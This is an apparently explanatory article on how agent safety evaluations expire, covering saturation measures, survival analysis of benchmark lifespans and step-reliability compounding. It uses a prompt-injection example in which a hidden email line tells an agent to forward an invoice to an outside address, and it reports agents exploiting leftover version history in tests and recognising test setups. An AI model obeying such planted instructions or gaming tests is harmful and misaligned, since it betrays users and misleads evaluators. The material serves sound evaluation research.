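# How long agent safety evaluations stay useful as AI agents improve

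## What an agent safety evaluation is and what it means for one to expire

An AI agent is an AI model, today nearly always a large language model, that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Agents write software, search the web, answer email and operate desktop programs. An agent safety evaluation tests whether such a system is dangerous. Some evaluations measure whether an agent can do something harmful when it tries, such as breaking into a computer network. Others measure whether it does harm in use, for instance by carrying out a criminal's request. AI companies and outside testers run both kinds, often before a model's release, and companies use the results to decide who gets access to the model and with what safeguards.

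Developers design each test for the agents of their day. Agents then improve, gain new tools, and sometimes find ways to pass without doing what the designers wanted to measure. At some point the result no longer supports the conclusion people draw from it, and the test has expired. To tell when that happens, we need to know what the test consists of and which conclusion it is being used to support.

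### The parts of an agent test

A user asks an email agent to read the morning's messages from a supplier and reply confirming the delivery date. Below the signature, one message has an extra line with an instruction for AI assistants to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material an agent reads and meant to divert it from its user's task.

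The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, turns that text into actions, carries them out, returns the results to the model and repeats the cycle. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of results from many agent benchmarks, defines an agent as the pair of model and scaffold, because one model can score very differently under two scaffolds. Anthropic's engineering guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, likewise says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model working together. For example, an email agent whose scaffold asks the user for permission before forwarding an attachment may pass a test that the same model fails without that step.

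The environment is the system the agent acts on, here a simulated mailbox with its messages, contacts and outgoing mail server. The action space is the set of actions the agent can take there, which are listing, opening, replying to, forwarding and deleting messages. The test can only reveal failures that are possible with these actions. For example, no planted line can get this agent to visit a malicious web page, because it has no action for opening one.

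Krsteski and colleagues write a task as a pair T = (I, s₀), where I is an instruction and s₀ is the starting state of the environment. In the email test, I is the user's request and s₀ is the mailbox with the poisoned message already in it. One run of the agent on the task is a trial, τ. Each grader vᵢ examines the trial and returns a result rᵢ = vᵢ(τ). Suppose the email test has two graders, one that checks that the supplier got a reply with the right date and one that checks that nothing went to the outside address. A scoring rule combines the results into a score S = f(r₁, …, r_N). Under the strictest rule, all-pass, S = r₁ × r₂, so the agent must both do the job and ignore the planted line.

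Both graders are necessary. An agent that never opens the mailbox leaks nothing, so a test with only the leak check would give it full marks for safety. The all-pass rule gives that agent a zero, but it gives the same score to an agent that confirmed the date and also sent the invoice to a thief. Because different combinations of results can produce the same S, Krsteski and colleagues keep the separate results next to the score wherever they can get them.

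Graders should check what happened in the environment rather than rely on the agent's report. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, recommend reading the simulated mail server's log instead of asking the model whether it sent the message. They also advise wiping and refilling the environment before every trial, so that nothing left from one run affects the next.

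An evaluation has many parts, so its score can go wrong in many places. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a score as the output of a pipeline that runs from building the task through recording the trial to scoring and reporting. They re-examined trials that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that about one in seven of those verdicts was wrong. In most of these cases the grader had rejected a valid solution, and in the rest the task was broken.

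### What an agent can do and what it does

The email test is a propensity test, which measures whether an agent does harm in use. If the agent is instead given the attacker's job, such as getting into a stranger's mailbox on a simulated company network, much the same setup becomes a dangerous-capability test, which measures whether an agent can do something harmful when it tries.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a model can do from what it would do. The two are easy to confuse in practice. An agent that lacks the skill to find the forwarding function will never leak an invoice, even if it is inclined to. To keep skill out of the measurement, the benchmark gives the model two simulated tools, along with a description saying that both achieve the same end and a warning that one is harmful. The safe tool then returns errors. A model that responds by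 using the harmful tool has shown an inclination to do harm, whether or not it has the skill to do equivalent damage on its own.

A high score on a dangerous-capability test comes close to demonstrating that the agent has the capability, at least under the test's conditions. A low score is much harder to interpret. People would like to use it for a rule-out, which means inferring from a failed test that a model lacks the capability. This inference assumes that an agent with the capability would have passed, which is true only if the tasks work, the agent really tried, and the testers put enough effort into elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget that bring out the best a model can do.

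*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) said that existing tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

Propensity tests usually run in the opposite direction, so low numbers are good. The common measure for injected instructions is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that get an agent to do the harmful thing. A high rate shows that the agent has a fault. A low rate shows only that the agent withstood these particular attacks in this particular setting. Concluding that it is safe in use again requires assuming that the test would have brought out the bad behaviour if the agent had been prone to it. In both kinds of test, an alarming result needs almost no assumptions about the test,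 while a reassuring one depends on them, and it is mostly the reassuring results that go out of date.

The two kinds also call for different measures. Model outputs vary between runs, so testers run many trials. If an agent succeeds with probability p in each independent trial, it succeeds at least once in k trials with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and every time with probability p^k. Anthropic calls these measures pass@k and pass^k. Pass@k suits a test of break-in skill, because an attacker needs to get in only once. A mail assistant has to resist planted instructions every time, so pass^k is the better measure for it. If it gives in to one in a hundred messages containing such instructions, it has about a 63% chance of leaking something over a hundred of them.

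Companies use dangerous-capability results mainly to decide on safeguards and on the form in which to release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the models, rates them High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and ties the safeguards to each model's capability profile. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. The general-use version blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity, and vetted customers get the more permissive version.

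A company cannot run its tests continuously, and a model may become more capable between rounds of testing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore describes a safety buffer. Developers set the alarm at a level of performance below the dangerous threshold, so that a model that triggers it has not yet reached that threshold.

Propensity results inform different decisions, such as whether to give an agent access to real mailboxes, how much it may do without asking, and which of two competing agents to buy. For example, the Claude card reports that Mythos 5.1 is the company's most robust model to date on an external prompt-injection benchmark. This comparison can be correct even if the model is not robust enough for a given job.

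### Useful life belongs to a claim

The useful life of a test is the time from its release until it no longer supports the claim or decision its developers built it for. The definition has to include the claim because validity is a property of how people interpret or use a score, not of the test alone. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adopts this principle from validity theory, the study of what test scores can support. It recommends stating the inference one wants to draw, listing the conditions under which every step of that inference holds, and then weakening the inference as far as the evidence for those conditions requires.

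A test expires for a given claim as soon as any condition the claim needs stops holding. If those conditions are c₁, …, cₙ, and condition cᵢ stops holding at time tᵢ, the test's useful life for that claim ends at the smallest of the tᵢ. The same test can have a different useful life for another claim that needs different conditions.

For example, the email test might be used to support three different claims. The claim that agent A obeys planted instructions less often than agent B requires attacks hard enough that the two agents get different scores. The claim that agent A is safe to connect to a company's mail requires far more, including attacks like those that real criminals send and a mailbox like the company's own. The claim that last week's update did not undo an earlier fix requires little more than a working test that is run honestly. The test may therefore no longer be useful for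 comparing the agents but still be fully useful for checking the update.

How long an evaluation stays useful also depends on the stakes of the decision it supports. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) describes the evidence behind a decision as decaying, at different rates for different systems, until it falls below the minimum that decision requires. Evidence falls below a stricter minimum sooner, so the same evidence can be too old for connecting an agent to a hospital's records but still recent enough for choosing a hobbyist's assistant.

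A test's result can expire while the test itself remains sound. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for keeping assurance evidence up to date, records the exact model, prompts, tools, permissions and memory behind each piece of evidence. When one of these changes, the evidence may be unaffected, need review by a person or require fresh testing, depending on how heavily it relied on what changed. If the company swaps the model inside its email agent, last month's result may expire, but rerunning the test will provide a current one. The test itself has expired if rerunning it would not produce a valid result.

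*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out that an old result is still evidence about the system the testers examined. Expiry does not prove a finding false either. Gilda and Gilda (2026) argue in *Position* that every score should carry an expiration date, after which they would treat the result as "uncertain, not disproved."

### Four ways to expire

A test is saturated when the best models all score so near the observed ceiling that they differ by less than the noise between runs, so the test can no longer separate them. The ceiling may be below a perfect score, because no agent can complete a broken task. A saturated test has run out of headroom, which is the distance between the best current score and the highest score the test can give. OpenAI wrote in its report on GPT-5 that its standard set of requests for forbidden content had become relatively saturated and no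 longer gave a useful signal of incremental change.

An evaluation can also lose its ability to rule out a dangerous capability while its scores still spread widely. Developers often cannot test the real harm. They cannot let an amateur try to build a bioweapon, for example, so they use a proxy they expect to be easier, such as exam questions about the process. An agent that fails the proxy presumably cannot manage the harder task either. Once agents begin to pass, the evaluation no longer rules out the harder task, but it does not show that they can do it. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic called the result of a simulated influence campaign inconclusive because a variant of the model without safeguards had scored in the range linked to a risk threshold, on a test that appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead of people.

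An evaluation can also expire because people stop using agents in the way it tested, even though the score remains true of the simulated mailbox. For instance, a test built around five email functions covers little of the exposure of an agent that now also reads calendars, browses the web and controls a desktop, since any of these can expose it to planted instructions. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) explains that this gap is easy to miss because a benchmark result can support several limited conclusions without supporting the chain of inferences someone builds from them. For example, "it resists injections in this mailbox" and "our staff use it mainly for mail" can both be true without establishing that "it is safe on our staff's computers".

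In the worst case, an evaluation's score no longer measures what it is meant to measure, even within the test. Agents may have seen the answers in training, found a flaw in the grader, or recognised that they are being tested and changed their behaviour. In some of its internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the version history left over from earlier trials.

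### Visible and silent expiry

Saturation is easy to see because scores are near-perfect, leaving the test little room to measure further improvement. But scores are misleading as a test approaches saturation. Only the hardest tasks remain, so, as Anthropic warns, a large gain in ability can show up as a small gain in score.

When an evaluation expires silently, its score does not change. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on validating agents, describes how a claim made at release can go stale without the system failing a release-time test. The recurring causes it lists are drift in the agent's memory or the documents it retrieves, changes to a tool's version or format, and shifts in the agent's surroundings or workload. Suppose the email agent acquires a memory that persists between sessions. An instruction planted by an attacker can now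 stay in that memory and take effect a week later. The test starts every trial from a clean mailbox and ends it after one reply, so it cannot detect this delayed attack, and the measured attack success rate stays the same.

Propensity tests are especially prone to this problem because the highest possible score is also the result developers want. If every agent resists every planted instruction, the agents may have become safe, the attacks may have become too weak, or the agents may have learned to recognize a test mailbox. The score is the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as results from stronger attacks, records of real use, or a close reading of transcripts. Mirto and colleagues want developers to write down in advance which changes invalidate a claim, which signals count as a warning, and how much retesting follows. Of the five areas of validation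 they surveyed, whether evidence stays valid over time had attracted the least research.

### What an expired test is still good for

A test that can no longer rank the newest agents can often stay useful for years. Anthropic describes capability tests that "graduate" into regression suites, sets of tasks that developers rerun after every change to check that nothing has broken. El Filali and Bedar call such a test a guardrail against backsliding. Saturation helps here because when an agent has passed nearly everything for months, a sudden run of failures stands out and points to the latest change. On a hard test with middling scores, the same drop would be hard to tell from noise.

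An expired evaluation can also still be used to test weaker models. Frontier agents may pass every task in a network-intrusion test while a small model that runs on a phone fails most of them. The small model's score still has room to rise, so the test still distinguishes one version from the next. It can even help rule out a dangerous capability in the small model, if the testers put as much effort into elicitation as they would for a large model and nobody has since given the small model a scaffold that makes up for its weaknesses.

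Some kinds of expiry make a test unreliable for catching regressions or for evaluating weaker models. A saturated test can still catch regressions because its score depends on the behaviour it is meant to measure. But if agents pass by recognising the test mailbox, an update could ruin their resistance to real injections and the regression suite would still show a perfect score. Once published answers enter the training data, they spoil a test for weak models as much as for strong ones.

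## How long benchmarks have lasted, and how their end is measured

Saturation is the only one of the four ways a test can expire that researchers have measured across many tests at once. Most of this work covers benchmarks, the public tests developers use to compare models in subjects such as mathematics, law and programming. Few benchmarks are safety tests, but benchmarks have years of dated scores, which researchers need to measure how long a test lasts.

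### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with a number between 0 and 1 that anyone can work out from a leaderboard. The number compares the gap between the leading models' scores with the gap that chance alone could produce.

The calculation starts from the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, both written as fractions. (Five, because most leaderboards in the study listed only five to seven recent, strong models.) Each score contains some luck, since another set of equally hard questions would have given a slightly different result. For a test of n questions, the usual estimate of that luck is the standard error, √(s(1 − s)/n). Akhtar and colleagues make one change to it. Their tests range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the true n the giant tests would hardly ever count as saturated.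 They therefore use an effective size of n^0.5, the square root of the number of questions. The standard error of the gap between first and fifth place is then

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n^0.5 + s₅(1 − s₅)/n^0.5 )

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and the saturation index is exp(−R²). If first and fifth place tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. If the gap is several times its standard error, the index is close to 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high, 0.9 or more very high, and anything from 0.01 up to 0.3 low.

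On a 1,000-question test where the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 93%, the effective size is 31.6, the standard error of the gap is about 0.060, R is about 0.34, and the index is about 0.89, which is high. If the formula uses all 1,000 questions instead of the effective size, the same scores give a standard error of 0.011, an R of 1.88, and an index of about 0.03, which is low.

This example is typical. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced the square root with the full size, only 11 of their 60 benchmarks (18.3%) kept the same label. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% did. The benchmarks' ranking changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in both cases. The index is therefore fairly good for comparing how saturated two benchmarks are, but poor for counting how many benchmarks are saturated.

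The labels are also odd by the study's own standard, which treats two models as statistically alike when R is at most 1.96. The example's R of 1.88 is below that, so a test can be labeled "low" in saturation even when it can't separate first place from fifth with 95% confidence. The label is "high" only if the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. However, the formula treats the two scores as independent even though both models answered the same questions, and a question-by-question comparison would usually detect smaller differences.

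Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated instead of saturated if the top models' scores are close together but well below the ceiling. But the ceiling of most tests is unknown, so they use the best observed score in its place. The best model is therefore always at the ceiling, and in practice the index measures only how close together the top scores are. For example, they give MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, an index of 0.92, with the top five models scoring between 98.2% and 99.2%. They rate LiveBench, a general test that its makers update regularly, as more saturated, with an index of 0.99, although its leading models score only around 79%.

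### What sixty benchmarks show

With the default settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Because so few labels stay the same when the settings change, "about half" is only a rough estimate of how many popular benchmarks are saturated, and the comparisons between groups of benchmarks are more informative than the total.

The study's abstract reports that saturation increases with age. Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those older than 60 months. The main text describes this trend as "modest and not statistically significant at conventional thresholds". If the three age groups were of similar size, the difference amounts to two or three benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, therefore treats the trend as suggestive rather than as a law of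 benchmark ageing. The evidence for age looks stronger in a regression that also includes test size, format, language and several other properties. Age and size are the most consistent predictors, and the full model explains 88% of the variation. However, a close fit is easy to get with that many predictors and only 60 cases.

Sample selection could also hide part of any effect of age. Akhtar and colleagues took most of their benchmarks from the reports that AI developers publish with new models, and included these only if they appeared in at least five reports. Every benchmark, whatever its source, also needed a reasonably current leaderboard. Developers tend to stop reporting a test once their models do well on it, so many old, saturated tests could not have been selected. The weak trend is therefore consistent with age having either a small or a large effect.

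Even a firm trend would not establish the cause. An older test has had more time to leak into training data, but it was also written for weaker models. Akhtar and colleagues favour the explanation that developers keep optimising against the same fixed target, but say they cannot establish this from their data. The cause matters to anyone building a safety test, because keeping the test secret helps against leaked answers but not if the test is too easy.

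The study finds no meaningful difference between the 56 public benchmarks and the 4 with private test data, and concludes that hiding the data does not prevent saturation. Four private benchmarks are too few to support that conclusion. If two of them were saturated, for example, an exact 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 7% to 93%, so private tests could last much longer than public ones or become saturated much sooner. The index also cannot distinguish a private test on which models really improved from a public one whose answers they had memorised, and protecting against memorisation is the main reason to keep a test private.

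Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because the formula for the index includes test size. With scores of 95% and 93%, a test of 100 questions gets an index of 0.97 and a test of 10,000 questions gets 0.70. More questions do allow finer distinctions, but the study cannot show how much of the association comes from this rather than from the formula. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

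It is doubtful how much of this applies to agents. Akhtar and colleagues restricted their sample to text benchmarks, which excludes OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop. They also included no hacking tests, such as Cybench or the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges. The sample does include a few agent tests, among them SWE-bench, which consists of real software bugs, and Terminal-Bench, where the agent works at a command line.

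Agent tests are often small because every task needs a working environment, and small tests raise the index. If a test has 40 tasks and the first- and fifth-ranked agents solve 60% and 40% of them, the index is 0.59, or moderate saturation, although the best agent fails 40% of the tasks. The formula also doesn't account for variation in agents' scores from run to run, and five leaderboard entries may all be the same model in different scaffolds.

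The sample may also overrepresent the kind of test that becomes obsolete soonest. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, calls the classic benchmark recipe obsolete. That recipe uses text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take a human expert at most several hours. According to the essay, tests that drop one of these features, for example by using images or much longer projects, still have plenty of room. Many agent tests are of this kind.

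### A fixed line at 80%

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, used a simpler rule. They took 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had used to present their models, and counted a benchmark as saturated once a model from any of those companies had reached 80%. By August 2025, 27 of the 52 were saturated.

A fixed threshold is easy to apply and needs no estimate of noise, but it can contradict the index. LiveBench, at 79%, would count as unsaturated under the 80% rule but almost completely saturated under the index. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, passed 80% in late 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7%, and kept rising for another year. The 80% rule is more useful to a company deciding on safeguards, which mostly needs to know whether models have become good at the test. A customer choosing between two agents mostly needs to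 know whether the test can still rank them, which the index measures.

In Deveci and Ataman's list, models had passed 80% on 16 of the 18 benchmarks released before 2024, 8 of the 16 from 2024, and 3 of the 18 from 2025. Of the 25 benchmarks where scores were still below 80%, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024. Models had therefore passed 80% on 24 of the 34 benchmarks released before 2025, or 71%. Deveci and Ataman's own conclusion is stronger: that models had already surpassed nearly every benchmark from before 2025.

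Sorted this way, the figures give a rough idea of how quickly benchmarks become saturated. In August 2025, the benchmarks from 2024 were between 8 and 20 months old, and half were saturated. This is probably faster than the average for all benchmarks, because the sample includes only tests that three companies chose to report, and companies like to report good scores.

### Why a snapshot cannot give a lifespan

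Both studies looked at benchmarks on a single occasion. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, had earlier followed scores over time for many more benchmarks. They collected 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision from Papers With Code, a public repository of results. Only about half had results from three or more dates. For 654 benchmarks with longer records, they sorted 1,079 curves of record scores by shape. 460 curves rose fairly steadily, 378 climbed early and then flattened, and 241, more than a fifth, stayed flat for a long time until a new method produced a sudden jump. A flat curve therefore does not always mean that a test has reached its end.

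The study also shows that it is hard to tell when a benchmark has ended. Ott and colleagues counted a benchmark as disbanded from the year it stopped receiving results. The number of disbanded benchmarks was highest in 2021, and they suspect this is partly because their data ended soon afterwards, so a benchmark awaiting its next result would have looked abandoned. They also estimate that the repository held only about a third of all published record scores, so some benchmarks that seemed abandoned may have been in regular use.

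Studies of human lifespans have the same problem, because some of the people in the data are still alive. We may know how long a saturated test lasted, but for a test still in use we know only how long it has lasted so far, so its lifespan is right-censored. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017), a survey of the field's methods, lists two other kinds of censoring. An observation is left-censored when the event had already happened by the time anyone looked, and interval-censored when we know only that it happened between two dates. Deveci and Ataman's count contains no exact lifespans. It gives an upper limit on how long the 27 benchmarks above the line took to get there, and a lower limit for the other 25.

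Benchmark lifespans look too short if benchmarks that are still useful are dropped from the data, or counted as if they had expired on the last day of observation. Among benchmarks released in the past year, the only ones with a known lifespan are those that expired within the year, so dropping the rest leaves mostly short-lived ones. Counting a benchmark as expired while it is still useful leaves out any useful life it has left. *SATzilla* (2011), a study of programs that solve logic problems, describes both shortcuts because its researchers had to stop some programs before they finished.

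Survival analysis uses each unfinished case for as long as someone observed it. The standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *Too much information* (2022), another study of logic solvers, writes in this form:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), taken over all times tᵢ ≤ t

S(t) is the estimated share of tests that last longer than t. Each tᵢ is an age at which at least one test ended, dᵢ is the number that ended at that age, and nᵢ is the number still running and under observation just before. A test still running at 13 months counts in every nᵢ up to that age, then leaves the calculation without counting as an ending. None of the three surveys used this method on their benchmarks.

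### From release to 90%

The table below gives the time from a benchmark's release until the first model scored 90% of the available points. Three of the MMLU scores come from *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a review of eight years of language models. The 90.0% MMLU score is the one Google reported for Gemini Ultra in December 2023. The first GPQA score comes from Akhtar and colleagues. Most of the others come from Stanford HAI's yearly *AI Index Report 2026*. Its scores stop early in 2026, so top scores may since have risen on some of the benchmarks where no model had reached 90%.

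| Benchmark | What models do | Released | Best scores | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | September 2020 | 43.9% (2020), 86.4% (2023), 90.0% (December 2023), 91.8% (late 2024) | About 39 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | November 2023 | 38.8% (2023), 87.7% (late 2024), 93% (2025) | Between 13 and 25 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder MMLU with ten answer options | June 2024 | 90.1% (November 2025), 91.2% (early 2026) | About 17 months |
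| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in dozens of subjects | January 2025 | Under 10% at first, 38.3% (2025) | Not reached in first year |
| WebArena | Multistep tasks on realistic websites | July 2023 | About 15% (2023), 74.3% (early 2026) | Not reached after about 30 months |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Technical work at a command line | 2025 | 20% (early 2025), 77.3% (early 2026) | Not reached in first year |
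| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | October 2025 | 2.5% (October 2025), 41.3% (November 2026) | Not reached after 13 months |

The seven tests are too few and too famous to represent benchmarks in general, but they can show how much the estimated lifetime depends on how we treat unfinished tests. Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench and the Remote Labor Index were all last scored by 13 months, before any test had ended, so they leave the calculation by then. MMLU-Pro ends at 17 months, when it is one of four tests still in the calculation, so the estimated share surviving is 3/4. GPQA Diamond ends at 25 months, its latest possible date, when it is one of three, which lowers the share to 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. By this estimate, half of such tests last longer than 25 months. If we had dropped the four unfinished tests, the share would have been one in three, because only MMLU of the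 other three lasted that long. If we had counted the unfinished tests as finished when last scored, it would have been two in seven.

The estimator assumes that tests stop being observed for reasons unrelated to how close they are to their end. This assumption fails for leaderboards, because developers drop a benchmark when it has become too easy. A test whose last reported score is 85% was probably near its end, and treating it as an ordinary unfinished case would make benchmarks look more durable than they are. The only real remedy is to keep running new models on old tests.

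Release dates can also be unreliable. Stanford HAI's curve for Terminal-Bench 2.0 begins in February 2025, two months before even the first version of the benchmark came out. Presumably the chart plots each score at the model's release date, regardless of when the test was run. An error of a few months hardly affects MMLU's measured lifespan, but it matters for tests that last a year or two.

The 90% line suits exam questions better than agent tasks. People complete about 78% of the WebArena tasks, so an agent that scores 74.3% nearly matches them, yet the table still lists the benchmark as "unfinished". If the line were 90% of the human score, agents would already have crossed it on WebArena. GPQA Diamond also has several possible end dates, depending on the measure. Models passed the human experts' score of 81.2% about a year after the benchmark's release and reached 90% during the following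 year. In May 2026, two and a half years after the release, Epoch AI wrote that the benchmark had shown "remarkable staying power" but was now clearly saturated.

Agents still have room to improve on the Remote Labor Index. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the benchmark still easily separates the strongest models. The highest attainable score is uncertain, but it is probably well below 100% because a second professional would not match the first on every project.

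There is only limited dated evidence that benchmarks are expiring faster and faster, though many writers believe they are. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that turnover has accelerated, citing about two useful years for GLUE (a language test from 2018), about four for MMLU, and an expected two for the coding test SWE-bench Verified. By these figures, SWE-bench Verified will last about as long as GLUE did. Stanford HAI writes that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months, but its leading example, Humanity's Last Exam, stood at only 38.3% at the time. The time models took to reach 90% fell from about 39 months on MMLU to about 17 on MMLU-Pro, which is better evidence because the two tests have a similar format. However, MMLU-Pro came out when models were already far stronger than in 2020, so it left the best models less room to improve from the start.

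### When saturation means mastery

Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is valid and the top models converge near its ceiling, they may simply have learned the task. In *Are AI Benchmarks Doomed?*, Epoch AI goes further and calls a saturated benchmark "not a problem". Even a test on which models score 100% on the day it comes out tells people something they did not know before. Saturation of a dangerous-capability test is bad news, but it does not mean the test has failed. If every leading model can break into a simulated network, the testers have learned that the models can defeat that network, and they need a harder one only for their next question.

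Some evidence suggests that high scores reflect dependable skill. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models that do well on a test also answer consistently when someone rephrases the questions. The study ran nine models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, each in 24 variants with different wording, added noise or other settings. A model counted as consistent on an example only if it gave the same answer in all 24 variants.

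On the easiest dataset, which asks whether a film review is positive, the models scored between 95% and 97% and were consistent on 81% to 94% of the examples. If their errors had fallen at random across the variants, they would have been consistent on only 33% to 54%. Across all models and datasets, the score accounted for 92% of the variation in consistency. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because a model that had memorised the original wording should do noticeably worse on the paraphrases, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues saw little sign of that.

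The result supports treating saturation as mastery for simple tasks with harmless variations. It does not extend to most agent safety tests, because the study included no closed models, tool use or deliberate attacks. Attackers look for wording that makes a model fail, so an agent could handle 24 harmless versions of an email request consistently and still obey a malicious 25th version.

The saturation index also cannot distinguish mastery from a faulty test, since both can produce scores clustered near the top. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind the index, describes saturation on a benchmark with known flaws as the worst case in its slides on the study, because people then believe that a question about capability is settled when it is not. The group adds that fixed lists of benchmarks in laws and policies are especially vulnerable, because lawmakers often cannot revise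 them as fast as the benchmarks become outdated.

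## How capability jumps turn failed tasks into completed ones

A dangerous-capability test can lose its most important use at scores far below saturation, the point where the best models cluster near the top of the scale. If testers want to show that no AI agent can break into a company network unaided, the claim fails as soon as one agent does it, even if that agent fails in seven attempts out of ten. Scores on a large set of short tasks often rise gradually enough to give some warning. But on a single long task, agents can go from never finishing to nearly always finishing within a model generation or two, largely because small gains in reliability at each step compound over many steps.

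### Thirty steps in a row

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent must get every one right, and it succeeds at each with the same probability p whatever happened before. Its chance of finishing is then pⁿ, and the average number of steps it completes before its first failure is p(1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p). For a task of 30 steps, this gives:

| Success per step | Chance of finishing | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing with one retry per step |
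|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 8.6 | 74% |
| 98% | 55% | 22.3 | 99% |
| 99.5% | 86% | 27.8 | 99.9% |

Suppose a task has 30 steps and an agent must succeed at every one to finish. An agent whose success rate per step rises from 50% to 90% has learned most of what the task requires, but its chance of finishing rises only from almost zero to 4%. Raising the rate per step to 98% increases that chance to 55%. Testers who record only whether the agent finished will therefore see little progress for a long time, then a sudden jump. Counting completed steps reveals the improvement earlier, since an agent with a 90% success rate per step completes eight or nine steps on average.

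The formula assumes that steps are independent and equally hard, but in real tasks neither is true. An agent that notices a failed step can often try it again. With one retry allowed, the 90% agent fails a step only if it fails twice, so its success per step rises to 99% and its chance of finishing to 74%. That is a bigger gain than improving to 98% without retries. An agent can therefore become much more likely to finish by learning to check its work, without getting better at any single step. The gain is smaller if the agent overlooks some of its errors, and there is none if it repeats the same mistake. If it overlooks half of them, it finishes 18% of the time. Errors can also make later steps harder. An agent that misreads the layout of a network early on may waste the rest of the run, and on a network with guards a clumsy step may end the attempt.

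Completion rates can also jump when an agent improves at a single hard step. In a 30-step task, an agent that succeeds 99.5% of the time at each of 29 steps but only 10% of the time at the remaining one completes about 9% of runs. If its successor succeeds at the hard step 90% of the time and is no better at anything else, it completes 78%. A broad improvement could produce the same overall score, so testers have to check where failed runs stopped to tell the two apart.

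### Repeated attempts and bigger budgets

An agent that completes a task in 5% of its attempts has a 79% chance of completing it at least once in 30 attempts, because 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79. Testers who stop after ten attempts have a 60% chance of seeing only failures. Ten straight failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any success rate up to about 26%.

A model can succeed at a task so rarely that a small test misses it. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. If there were 300 attempts, a tester running only ten would have had a 94% chance of seeing no successes, and would have been wrong to conclude that the model couldn't do the task.

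The 79% figure also holds only if the attempts are independent. If the 5% means that the agent always succeeds against one company in twenty and always fails against the others, then 30 attempts on the same company are no more likely to succeed than one. Thirty attempts on 30 different companies still give a 79% chance of at least one success, and many criminals do not care which company they rob. An attacker can also repeat attempts easily only if the failures go unnoticed.

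Giving a model more attempts is one form of elicitation, and letting it work for longer is another. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested the second form on 12 models and seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave the models token budgets well above the published defaults (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The models could also replace old material with a summary when they ran out of room, and submit more than one answer.

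Larger token budgets helped much more on some tests than on others. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from one million tokens to ten million increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. All ten models that attempted a set of 71 hacking challenges were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even their scores at that limit understate what they can do. Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones, so a test with a fixed budget may underestimate each generation by more than the last.

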